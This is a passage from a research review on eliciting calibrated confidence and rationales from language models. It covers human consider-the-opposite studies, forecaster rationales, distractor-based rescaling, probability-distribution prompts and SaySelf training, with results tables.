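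If that is right, the exercise works much like lowering the confidence in every answer by a few points, without showing which answers are wrong. The results are inconclusive. A measure of the difference in accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence answers rose from 0.009 to 0.018 in the first experiment, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested the same remedy in experiments on two other biases. One was the tendency to judge new evidence on a social issue by whether it suits one's existing view, and the other was the tendency to look for confirmation of one's impression of someone's personality. Lord and colleagues either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. In both experiments, this reduced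 bias more than telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

In a prompt, telling a model to be careful or well calibrated resembles the instruction to be fair, while asking it for the best case against its answer gives it a specific task. However, the experiments measured bias in people's judgments, not the accuracy of stated probabilities, so they support the remedy for overconfidence only indirectly.

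The record since then is mixed. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), some lawyers listed reasons they might not achieve their goals in a case, but this did not improve their calibration. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports partial success against anchoring, the influence of an earlier figure on later judgments. Among people who had seen a high anchor, those who considered the opposite put their likelihood of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for the others, but their ratings of the supplier's service were not reliably lower. The review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* finds plenty of laboratory evidence from students that the strategy reduces overconfidence, and some positive results for managers and police officers.

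### When more reasons backfire

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing ten reasons against an answer can help less than listing two. They were studying hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some also read that the British had won, and an equal number read that the Gurkhas had. The students then listed either two or ten ways the war could have turned out differently, or none.

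In the second of two experiments, with 79 students, those who had not read the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning. Those who knew the outcome and listed no thoughts said they would have given the winner 58%. Those who listed two thoughts about how the other side could have won said 54%, which was not reliably different from either figure. Listing ten such thoughts raised the figure to 68%, the highest of the four groups.

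Sanna and colleagues attribute this to how hard the task felt. People who struggle to think of a tenth way the war could have gone differently may take the struggle as a sign that there are few such ways. Students asked for ten thoughts managed 8.8 of the ten on average, and the median difficulty rating was 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for two thoughts. Students who found the task harder tended to give the actual outcome a higher probability, with a correlation of 0.78.

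A long list could also backfire because later thoughts are probably weaker than earlier ones, and a string of weak objections may make the original outcome look secure. Two follow-up studies favor the explanation based on difficulty. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes showed the same backfire effect as people who listed many thoughts. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed four or twelve ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased hindsight bias, unless people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, in which case the trend reversed.

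These results conflict less with the 1980 experiments than they first seem to. Koriat and colleagues asked people for every reason they could find but let them stop when they ran out. People gave about three reasons per question, spread over both options, so they may have stopped before the search became discouraging. The judgments also differed, since people in the 1980 experiments judged their confidence in an answer, while people in the other study judged an event whose outcome was known.

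The two explanations have different implications for rationales. Koriat (2012) placed the 1980 explanation among theories in which confidence depends on information, specifically the balance of evidence for the two answers. If the effort of finding the evidence also matters, the same ten objections could make their author more confident and a reader less so. Nobody could then predict from the text alone how a rationale would affect its author's confidence.

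### What accurate forecasters write

Written forecasts offer evidence from outside the laboratory. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) uses data from Good Judgment Open, a website where members of the public forecast world events and can explain their reasoning. The researchers collected 55,099 forecasts with explanations from 2,284 people, ranked the forecasters by Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, and compared the top 500 with the bottom 500.

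The better forecasters wrote longer explanations, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks, compared with 47 for the others. They expressed uncertainty more often, quoted outside sources more often, used less emotional language, and referred more to past events and less to the present and future. The phrases most typical of the top group included "it seems unlikely", and those most typical of the bottom group included "will continue to". A program using only the text identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

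*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) looked for two more specific features. One was a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such events happen. For example, forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017, which gives at least a rough frequency to start from.

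The other feature was dialectical complexity, meaning how far a writer works through the tension between competing views. Karvetski and colleagues contrast it with elaborative complexity, which means giving many reasons for a single view. They describe dialectical complexity as more "howevers" and elaborative complexity as more "moreovers". The distinction is close to the one between contradicting and supporting reasons in the 1980 experiments.

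In a 2019 tournament with 485 paid forecasters, accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with dialectical complexity (discussing the other side) and 0.18 with use of comparison classes. Elaborative complexity, at 0.11, was no better a predictor than word count, at 0.12. In an earlier tournament, from 2010 to 2015, the correlation was 0.32 for comparison classes and 0.28 for dialectical complexity. Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Tentative words such as "maybe" had a correlation of 0.17 in the 2019 tournament but only 0.03 in the earlier one, so discussing the other side seems to be a better sign of accuracy than hedging.

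None of this shows that writing about comparison cases or opposing views makes a forecast more accurate. Knowledgeable people may have more past cases and counterarguments to write about. The earlier tournament helps separate cause from correlation because its organizers randomly assigned people to receive training in probability or not, and to work alone or in teams. In the fourth year, the organizers also told some forecasters they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, which recommended comparison classes.

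| Forecasters in year four | Words per rationale | Accuracy, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals | 46 | 0.01 |
| Trained individuals judged on their rationales | 62 | 0.00 |
| Trained teams | 54 | 0.21 |
| Trained teams judged on their rationales | 73 | 0.18 |

Judging people on their rationales made the rationales longer but the forecasts no better, although an analysis of all four years found a small benefit of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team. After adjusting for the length of the rationales, all three treatments raised the score for comparison classes by the same amount, 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasters can evidently add the features of a good rationale without gaining much accuracy. The groups are not fully comparable, because Karvetski and colleagues included only people who had written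 enough rationales to analyze, but the result suggests that rewarding a model for features such as the word "however" may not improve its accuracy much.

Forecasters also reported their own methods unreliably. In the fourth year, they ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for a program that looked for comparison classes in the text of the rationales. The forecasters' answers often differed from the program's results for the same rationale.

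### Having a model consider rival answers

*Think Twice Before Assure* (Li et al., 2024) was an early attempt to apply this idea to language models. It has the model justify each of several candidate answers before rating one of them. Because the model argues for every candidate rather than against its chosen one, the method most resembles the 1980 follow-up, in which people wrote a reason for each option and did not improve. The method might still help models, because the justifications put evidence about every candidate into the text the model reads before stating a number. But models can also write fluent arguments for false answers, so the comparison helps only if the better answer tends to get the better argument.

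*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) describes a method that takes rival answers into account without asking for reasons. The model answers a question and then generates several plausible alternatives, called distractors. It rates its confidence in each answer, including its own, in a separate session without seeing the others. If it gives high confidence to several answers that can't all be true, the method scales down its confidence in its original answer.

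The reason for doing this is what Wang and Stengel-Eskin call suggestibility. When a model knows little about a subject, they argue, the mere presence of a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. Asked about a person it doesn't recognize, Kang Ji-hwan, it might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in another session, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The rescaling is:

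rescaled confidence = c₀ / max(1, c₀ + Σ wᵢcᵢ)

where c₀ is the confidence in the model's own answer, cᵢ is the confidence in distractor i, and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1.

The confidences in the two birth years add up to 1.2, so dividing by this total lowers the confidence in 1980 from 60% to 0.6 / 1.2 = 50%. If the model also gives 40% to 1985, the total rises to 1.6 and the confidence in 1980 falls to 37.5%.

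The weights prevent double counting. If the third claim were "Kang Ji-hwan's year of birth is 1990", it would repeat the second, so each would get a weight of one half and the total would stay at 1.2. A distractor that doesn't contradict the model's answer gets a weight near zero. A small separate model estimates whether claims repeat or contradict each other.

The 1 in the formula keeps the rescaling from raising confidence when the total is low, since a low total may only mean that the list left out an answer the model would have found plausible. If the model gave 60% to its answer and 10% to each of two rivals, the total would be 0.8, and dividing by it would raise the confidence to 75%. With the 1 in the formula, the confidence stays at 60%.

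The full method averages the rescaled figure with the share of repeated attempts that produce the same answer. In the example with three birth years, if two of five attempts gave 1980, the final confidence would be the average of 37.5% and 40%, or about 39%. The table shows results for a small open model on TriviaQA and for GPT-4.1, since superseded, on SimpleQA.

| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
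|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Rating rescaled by rivals | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Rescaled rating averaged with agreement | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

Rescaling improved both calibration and ranking for these models, which a flat discount could not have done. The model's confidence in the rivals therefore carries information about whether its own answer is right. The rivals have to be real alternatives, though. Without the weights, the ECE of Qwen3-8B's rescaled rating on TriviaQA was 0.358 and its AUROC was 0.778, both worse than with no rescaling. A rationale that lists the same answer in three wordings could similarly mislead a reader.

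For most of these ratings, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked the model whether an answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes" over "No", rather than a number it wrote. They also tried a version for models that reveal only their text, with written confidences and a simpler way of generating rival answers. In that version, the rescaled confidence for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.213 and an AUROC of only 0.607. Counting how often repeated answers agreed ranked the answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.750.

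The formula also assumes that suggestibility inflates confidence in every competing claim by the same factor. If a model rightly gives its answer 90% but overestimates two rivals at 30% each, rescaling cuts its confidence in the answer to 60%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the underlying idea on 1,000 TriviaQA questions by adding up Qwen3-8B's confidence in its answer and the distractors. As they expected, the total was higher on average when the answer was wrong, but it often exceeded 1 when the answer was right too. They attribute this to educated guesses, which can be correct even though the model is unsure.

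Rating the rivals in separate sessions matters because a model that sees them together can simply make its figures add up to 100%. Prompts that ask for several answers and their probabilities in one response therefore lose the information in the total, though they may have other advantages, such as giving the reader a list of alternatives. The distractor method gives the reader only a number. Because a formula weighs the rivals, the method's success doesn't show that a model would weigh them well in a written rationale.

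### Whether the human explanation applies to models

Overconfidence may have different causes in people and in models. According to the 1980 explanation, people favor the answer they have chosen, so someone who chooses ancient Rome should underrate the case for ancient India. A suggestible model would overrate both answers when it saw them separately. *Known Unknowns* (2015) proposes that people's confidence also depends on what they know they don't know. Suggestibility is closer to this idea, because it begins with missing knowledge rather than one-sided use of the evidence.

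The high totals for wrong answers fit suggestibility, but they don't rule out favoritism, because in separate sessions the model has no record of its earlier choice to defend. Researchers could test for favoritism by showing a model the same answer twice, once as its own and once as somebody else's. If it favors its own choices as people do, its confidence should be higher when the answer is presented as its own.

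Koriat and colleagues' second experiment would also be easy to repeat with models. Researchers would fix the answer, have the model write a supporting reason, a contradicting reason or an equally long passage about something else, and then ask how confident it is. If the explanation for humans also applies to models, only the contradicting reason should help. It would need to lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, since an equal drop wouldn't help distinguish them. Mei and colleagues had models look for flaws in their reasoning, but measured only calibration error, so their test doesn't show whether confidence fell more for wrong answers.

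Models also allow an experiment that is impossible with people, who remember what they have already read. Researchers could put a strong objection into a rationale, record the model's stated confidence, and then restart from the same point with a weak objection. A model that weighs objections should lower its confidence more for the strong one, whereas the volunteers in 1980 apparently did not distinguish between strong and weak objections.

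It is less clear whether asking a model for ten objections would backfire. A model can write ten fluent objections whether or not ten good ones exist, and it has no known equivalent of feeling that the next one is hard to find. The words it writes might become less predictable as it runs out of good objections, and this could affect its confidence in a similar way. Researchers could test this by having one copy of a model write ten objections to an answer and giving the finished list to a second copy that had written none. If both copies became more confident by the same amount, weak objections would be enough to explain the backfire. If only the first did, writing the list would have to be the cause.

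## Three ways of asking for confidence, compared

A prompt can ask a model for one answer and a confidence, for a few guesses with a probability each, or for every plausible answer with probabilities that add up to 100%. Wang and colleagues compared the three and found that models were usually best calibrated when they had to divide 100% among all plausible answers. They also wrote that the characteristics of an effective rationale remain undefined.

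### The prompts

All three prompts include an instruction to reason step by step. With the single-confidence prompt, the model works out an answer, reasons about its confidence in that answer, and states the answer and the confidence. With the top-k prompt, it gives its k best guesses and the probability that each is correct, and the guess with the highest probability counts as its answer. Wang and colleagues set k to two. With their own prompt, which elicits a verbalized probability distribution, the model proposes several possible answers, reasons about its confidence in each, and gives them probabilities that must sum to 1. On open questions, one of the answers must be "None of the above", which covers every answer the model did not list.

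They mention "What was Michael Jackson's first album?" as a question with several plausible answers. A model might respond as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Single confidence | *Off the Wall*, 90% |
| Top-2 | *Off the Wall*, 80%; *Got to Be There*, 40% |
| Distribution | *Off the Wall*, 50%; *Got to Be There*, 35%; *Ben*, 5%; none of the above, 10% |

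The right answer is *Got to Be There*, so the model is wrong each time, but with the distribution prompt it gives its wrong answer much lower confidence. The top-2 probabilities add up to 120% even though only one album can be the first, an error that the sum-to-1 rule prevents.

Tian and colleagues introduced top-k prompting in 2023, drawing on the consider-the-opposite experiments. In their tests on GPT-4, asking for four guesses instead of one lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on two datasets but raised it on TriviaQA, according to Jhang's summary in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026). Cheng Wang and colleagues first studied verbalized distributions in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024). They used only questions with a fixed set of answers, and it remained unclear how the method compared with other prompts.

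### Results without training

Wang and colleagues used five datasets. Three are multiple-choice, which they call closed. Of these, MedQA and the much harder MedXpertQA cover medicine, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. The two open datasets are HotpotQA, used without the passages that normally accompany its questions, and MedCaseReasoning, which consists of clinical cases to diagnose. They kept only the 644 MedCaseReasoning cases that GPT-5 could solve. The table gives average results for the smallest and one of the largest of their main models. Newer models have since replaced both.

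| Model and prompt | Closed: ECE | Closed: AUROC | Open: ECE | Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, single confidence | 0.425 | 0.658 | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-4B, top-2 | 0.393 | 0.655 | 0.570 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-4B, distribution | 0.202 | 0.670 | 0.331 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4.1, single confidence | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4.1, top-2 | 0.178 | 0.734 | 0.186 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4.1, distribution | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.100 | 0.718 |

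The prompts ranked in the same order on ECE for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy differed by at most 2.5 points between prompts for any of these models, so the improvement comes almost entirely from the stated confidences. The distribution prompt also gave the best AUROC in every case.

The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. On MedXpertQA, Qwen3-4B got about 17% of the questions right, and the distribution prompt cut its ECE from 0.808 to 0.472, which is still very poor. GPT-4.1 got 40% right on the same dataset, but its Brier score of 0.309 was worse than the 0.24 it would have scored by always stating 40% confidence. On MMLU-Pro, its Brier score of 0.124 was better than the 0.16 it would have scored by always stating its overall accuracy.

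On MedQA, where most of the models did well, the distribution prompt gave the highest ECE of the three prompts for four of the six models. GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.073 with the distribution prompt and 0.053 with a single confidence. It got 94% of the questions right, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.06 of the 0.073, and the rest must be underconfidence. Spreading probability over rival answers can make a model too cautious if it is nearly always right, though it helps a model that is often wrong.

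### Which instructions matter

Asking for more guesses made little difference by itself. When Qwen3-4B answered MMLU-Pro questions with the top-k prompt, its ECE was 0.230 with two guesses, 0.233 with four and 0.216 with a probability for every option. With the distribution prompt, which also covers every option but requires the probabilities to sum to 1, its ECE was 0.091.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the distribution prompt. Each cell in the table shows the ECE, then the AUROC.

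| Version | Qwen3-4B, closed | Qwen3-4B, open | GPT-4.1, closed | GPT-4.1, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.202 / 0.670 | 0.331 / 0.681 | 0.136 / 0.760 | 0.100 / 0.718 |
| Without "None of the above" | not applicable | 0.501 / 0.597 | not applicable | 0.126 / 0.688 |
| Without the sum-to-1 rule | 0.391 / 0.629 | 0.435 / 0.693 | 0.223 / 0.680 | 0.175 / 0.733 |
| Without the rule, then normalized by hand | 0.145 / 0.645 | 0.302 / 0.636 | 0.109 / 0.750 | 0.125 / 0.674 |

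"None of the above" matters because the sum-to-1 rule is harmful when the list is incomplete. Suppose a model gives one diagnosis 20%, another 10% and "None of the above" 70%. If it drops the last entry and keeps the proportions, the first diagnosis rises to 67%. The change hurt the smaller model's results much more, probably because it was worse at listing the plausible answers.

A "none of the above" option works only if the model notices that the right answer is missing, and *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) suggests that this depends heavily on the material. The researchers removed every correct choice from lists and added the option. Models picked it for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random choices. With plausible wrong choices, they picked it for 79% to 88% of lists on HotpotQA but only 7% to 37% on ECtHR, a set of European human rights cases. Without the option, their mean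 confidence in a wrong choice was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and dataset.

Removing the sum-to-1 rule made calibration worse in all four columns. For Qwen3-4B on closed datasets, it erased nearly all of the advantage over top-2 prompting. Ranking, measured by AUROC, got worse on closed datasets and slightly better on open datasets.

Normalizing by hand means letting the model state any probabilities and then dividing each by their total. This is similar to Wang and Stengel-Eskin's distractor method, but without the weights. It gave a lower ECE than the full prompt in three of the four columns, but the benefit came from the hardest questions. GPT-4.1's ECE fell from 0.290 to 0.115 on MedXpertQA but rose from 0.045 to 0.129 on MMLU-Pro. Wang and colleagues explain that models give similar probabilities to many answers when a question is hard, so division lowers the top probability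 a lot, and low confidence is better calibrated on questions that models mostly get wrong.

The division can also change how answers rank. An answer at 90% with one rival at 60% drops to 60%, while an answer at 70% with one rival at 10% rises to 87.5%. Compared with using the raw probabilities, dividing raised GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.680 to 0.750 on closed datasets but lowered it from 0.733 to 0.674 on open ones. One possible reason is that an open list can contain the same answer in two wordings, and without weights both count toward the total.

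Wang and colleagues then tested whether more detailed instructions would work as well as the distribution prompt. They used a longer single-confidence prompt from Damani and colleagues, with guidance to consider alternative approaches and list plausible uncertainties. Its ECE was higher than the distribution prompt's for each of four models on both open datasets. For GPT-4.1 on MedCaseReasoning, ECE was 0.349 with the long prompt, 0.263 with the short single-confidence prompt and 0.030 with the distribution prompt.

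They conclude that the benefit comes from having to produce a distribution, not from more elaborate instructions. The ECE figures reasonably support this, but the long prompt also helped somewhat. On HotpotQA, it lowered Qwen3-4B's ECE from 0.647 to 0.455 and gave an AUROC of 0.739, better than the distribution prompt's 0.714. Telling a small model to think about alternatives helped it separate right answers from wrong ones, even though its confidences stayed far too high.

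### Training and computation

Reinforcement learning narrowed the average gap between the prompts. Wang and colleagues used the calibration reward from Damani and colleagues and gave a score of −1 to any distribution that did not sum to 1. These are the results for Qwen3-4B after training:

| Dataset | Used in training | ECE, single confidence | ECE, top-2 | ECE, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
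| MedQA | Yes | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| MMLU-Pro | No | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.052 |
| MedXpertQA | No | 0.688 | 0.581 | 0.451 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| MedCaseReasoning | No | 0.454 | 0.260 | 0.156 |

On HotpotQA, the gap between a single confidence and a distribution shrank from 0.325 to 0.025. On MedCaseReasoning, which was not used in training, it grew slightly, from 0.272 to 0.298. A model can apparently learn good calibration on familiar questions with any of the prompts, but the prompt still matters on unfamiliar ones. The differences in ranking were smaller. Averaged over the open datasets, AUROC after training was 0.742 for a single confidence, 0.752 for top-2 and 0.748 for the distribution.

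The reward depended only on the probability of the chosen answer, so Wang and colleagues also scored the whole distribution. They used a version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all the options and runs from 0 (best) to 2. Training improved Qwen3-4B's score on all three closed datasets, but on MedXpertQA it only fell from 1.190 to 1.124. Giving every option the same probability scores below 1 (1 − 1/n with n options), so even after training, the model's distributions on that dataset were worse than uniform ones.

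Training a model to list answers may also make it worse at choosing one. Qwen3-8B-Base got 24.5% of MedCaseReasoning right after training with the distribution prompt, compared with 26.4% after training with a single confidence. Wang and colleagues noticed that the model trained with the distribution prompt often gave several candidates the same probability. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop when they trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence for each. On a set of patient descriptions with several acceptable diagnoses, its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. Its lists did contain more correct diagnoses, with an average of 0.77 per list compared with 0.65 across three separate attempts by the single-answer model.

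The distribution prompt needs less computation than its rivals only when the model answers each question several times. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 16 responses to each MMLU-Pro question, added up the confidences for each answer and normalized the totals. With distributions, this matched the strongest rival method's best Brier score with nearly six times less computation. Adding up single confidences worked worse than counting how often each answer appeared. For one response, however, the distribution prompt uses more tokens, because the model has to discuss more answers.

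### Failure on olympiad mathematics

The distribution prompt did badly on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mathematical derivation leads to one result, with few plausible alternatives. Each row shows Qwen3-4B before and after training on easier mathematics problems.

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single confidence | 73.4% → 73.7% | 0.239 → 0.229 | 0.741 → 0.776 |
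| Top-2 | 68.4% → 72.9% | 0.281 → 0.201 | 0.774 → 0.786 |
| Distribution | 67.0% → 74.0% | 0.305 → 0.205 | 0.653 → 0.775 |

Before training, the distribution prompt lowered accuracy by more than six points and raised ECE by about as much. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean stated confidence is the sum of accuracy and ECE, or about 97% with each of the three prompts. Asking for alternatives therefore seems to have made the answers worse without lowering the model's stated confidence. Training restored the accuracy and brought ECE slightly below that of a single confidence, but stated confidence that is off by 20 points is still poorly calibrated. Training also isn't an option for anyone who can only prompt an existing model.

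Other researchers have had similar trouble with mathematics. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, found that DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidences had a mean ECE of 0.321 to 0.402. They reduced it to between 0.137 and 0.163 by having two other models read the solution and counting the points where their next-token predictions strongly disagreed. *DirEAG* (2026) keeps the stated confidences but collects several for each problem, corrects their scale, and adds a "null state" for cases where no candidate answer is right. The null state has the same purpose as "None of the above", but a formula handles it instead of the model.

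### Replications and newer models

Wang and Zhang ran the best replication, using the same three prompts on newer versions of some models and on mostly different datasets. Averaged over four models and three open datasets, the ECE was 0.235 for a single confidence, 0.210 for top-2 and 0.141 for the distribution. The AUROCs, in the same order, were 0.722, 0.746 and 0.771. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the distribution again had the lowest ECE, at 0.089 compared with 0.173 and 0.156, but top-2 ranked the answers slightly better. When they combined five responses per question, the ECEs on the open datasets differed less between prompts, at 0.121, 0.119 and 0.086.

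In their results for GPT-5-mini on CoQA, the easiest of the open datasets, asking for a distribution instead of a single confidence raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.803 but also raised the ECE from 0.010 to 0.103. The model got over 94% of the questions right both times, so most of the added calibration error must be underconfidence. The distribution would be better for choosing which answers to double-check, but a user who reads the percentage literally would be better off with the single confidence.

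GPT-5-mini was also one of two reasoning models in the original study, where its average ECE was 0.154, 0.143 and 0.104 for the three prompts. Wang and colleagues write that long reasoning mostly made confidence estimates worse, which seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models express their confidence better. But the results for the other reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, were mixed. With the single-confidence prompt, its ECE was lower than that of the ordinary Qwen3-4B on all five datasets, but its AUROC was also lower on four.

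*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared top-k prompting with other methods by how well someone would do by acting on the stated confidence. This person accepts an answer only if the confidence is at least some threshold t. Accepting a right answer gains 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining scores nothing. At a threshold of 90%, accepting a wrong answer loses 9 points. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer with confidence s scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer therefore scores −1.40 at 90% confidence and −3.62 at 99%.

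On SimpleQA, asking for three guesses gave the best score for all five models tested. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25. But every model's score stayed below zero, so a person using these confidences would have done better by declining every answer. Accuracy and ranking hardly changed, so asking for three guesses mainly lowered the confidences. A standard statistical correction fitted on other SimpleQA questions lowered them more effectively, bringing Llama's score to 0.02 without changing the prompt. Asking a model to reflect on its three guesses in a separate step made the scores worse than the guesses alone.

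Jhang asked more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to estimate how likely a statement was before and after reading a new piece of information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival should make rain seem less likely. The models gave either one probability or five candidate probabilities with weights, which Jhang averaged. In all 15 setups, the averages were at the extremes of the scale less often than the single probabilities were. The averages sometimes also changed less in response to the new information, by as much as 13.7 points. The candidates were estimates for a single statement, not rival answers, so the result applies only indirectly to the distribution prompt. Still, it raises the possibility that a less extreme confidence is also less sensitive to evidence.

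Wording is another reason to doubt all of these comparisons. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that rewording the request for a confidence changed the stated values more than rewording the request for an answer did (stability scores of 0.913 and 0.986, respectively). Wang and colleagues used one main wording for each method on a given dataset, and Wang and Zhang reused those templates. The top-k prompt also lacks the explicit instruction to reason about confidence that the other two contain, which could explain some of its disadvantage.

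### What the comparison says about rationales

One MMLU-Pro question shows that a better-looking rationale may have little to do with a better confidence figure. The question asks what advertisements must not do and gives nine options. Qwen3-4B chose the right one with all three prompts, that they must not encourage unsafe practices, cause distress or fear, or cause serious offence. It stated 98% confidence with the single-confidence prompt and 95% with the top-2 prompt, while also giving 35% to a runner-up. It stated 60% with the distribution prompt and divided the rest among the other eight options.

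Wang and colleagues present the third response as a more careful analysis. It says more about the rival options, but it labels the chosen one "Strongly correct" and gives no evidence against it. Much of the rest is arithmetic. The model's probabilities add up to 115%, so it trims the least likely options until the total is 100% and leaves the chosen option at 60%. Its squared error on this question is 0.16, compared with 0.0004 for the single confidence. One case cannot show which prompt is better calibrated, but here the lower confidence does not follow from the reasons given.

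The results for normalizing by hand support the same conclusion. If dividing the probabilities by their total after the model has finished writing can match or beat the calibration of the full prompt, then good calibration is weak evidence of good reasoning. Ranking is better evidence. The AUROC was 0.010 to 0.045 higher when the model worked out the distribution itself than when Wang and colleagues normalized it, which may be because the model reconsiders its answers while making the probabilities add up to 1. Longer responses could also explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues did not hold length fixed.

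The study gives a good answer to a narrower question than the one it raises. It identifies which instructions produce better confidence numbers. For questions with several plausible answers, requiring a complete distribution is the best supported of the three. But Wang and colleagues did not score the rationales, or replace or edit them to see whether the confidence would change.

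## Whether the rationale covers everything the model might have answered

A prompt can make a model list every plausible answer, but calibration scores don't show whether the model would have given those answers. Researchers can check this by asking the model the same question many times and comparing its answers with the list. The sampled answers and their frequencies form the answer distribution, and distributional coverage is how completely and proportionately a rationale reports that distribution.

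### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gives A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. A simple way to score a rationale is to take the difference between the reported and actual share of each answer, add up the differences and halve the total:

distance = ½ Σ |reported share − actual share|

A distance of 0 means the rationale matches the answers exactly, and 1 means they have nothing in common.

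| Rationale | A | B | C | D | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Lists A, B and C as equals | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gives the proportions | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Names A and an invented rival, D | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0.40 |

In the table, a rationale that names one answer counts as giving that answer all the probability. If the model also stated 60% confidence in A, a reader would know that the remaining 40% belonged to other answers, but not which ones. All four rationales could come with the same 60%, and the usual scores would not distinguish them.

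Listing more answers doesn't always improve coverage. If the model gave A 96 times and B and C twice each, a rationale naming only A would be at a distance of 0.04 from the model's answer distribution, while one listing all three as equally likely would be at 0.63. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time should name only that answer.

### Training on a hundred attempts

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained a model to write rationales about disagreements among its own answers. They started with Mistral-7B, a small, now obsolete open model, and had it answer each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions 100 times. A program grouped responses with similar meanings and picked one at random from each group. GPT-4 then read these responses, with their frequencies, and explained in one to three sentences why the model was uncertain.

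GPT-4 wrote in the first person, as if it were the model being trained. It was instructed not to mention multiple responses or say which was correct, because the trained model would write only one response and would have no answer key.

The prompt's example is a question about which actor is married to the actress who starred in *Sky High*. Kristen Bell accounts for 33% of the responses, Kelly Clarkson for 17% and Kelly Preston for 6%. The sample explanation names all three and gives Bell "a high probability". This covers more of the responses than naming one actress would, but it omits the other 44%, and a reader would not guess that Bell's share was only a third.

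Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write its reasoning and answer, then the rationale, then a confidence from 1 to 10. They based the target confidence on the share of the 100 responses that fell in the same group as a correct one. They dropped questions with no correct response, so every answer in this stage of training was right, including those with a low target confidence.

Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

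reward = 1 − 2(c − q)²

where c is the outcome (1 or 0) and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 0% earns as much as a right answer at 100%, which is the loophole that Damani and colleagues later closed. It did little harm here, as accuracy on HotpotQA was 35.9% with this stage and 37.1% without it. But the reward ignores what the rationale says, so nothing in this stage encouraged coverage.

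To test whether the rationales helped, Xu and colleagues trained another version without them. Each cell gives the result with rationales, then without.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35.9% / 36.5% | 0.356 / 0.375 | 0.716 / 0.493 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.5% / 49.6% | 0.337 / 0.361 | 0.611 / 0.495 |
| StrategyQA | 59.6% / 42.2% | 0.391 / 0.394 | 0.607 / 0.457 |
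| FEVER | 53.9% / 48.5% | 0.370 / 0.385 | 0.648 / 0.483 |
| HaluEval | 84.3% / 76.5% | 0.266 / 0.429 | 0.732 / 0.489 |
| ParaRel | 63.2% / 57.1% | 0.327 / 0.473 | 0.682 / 0.485 |

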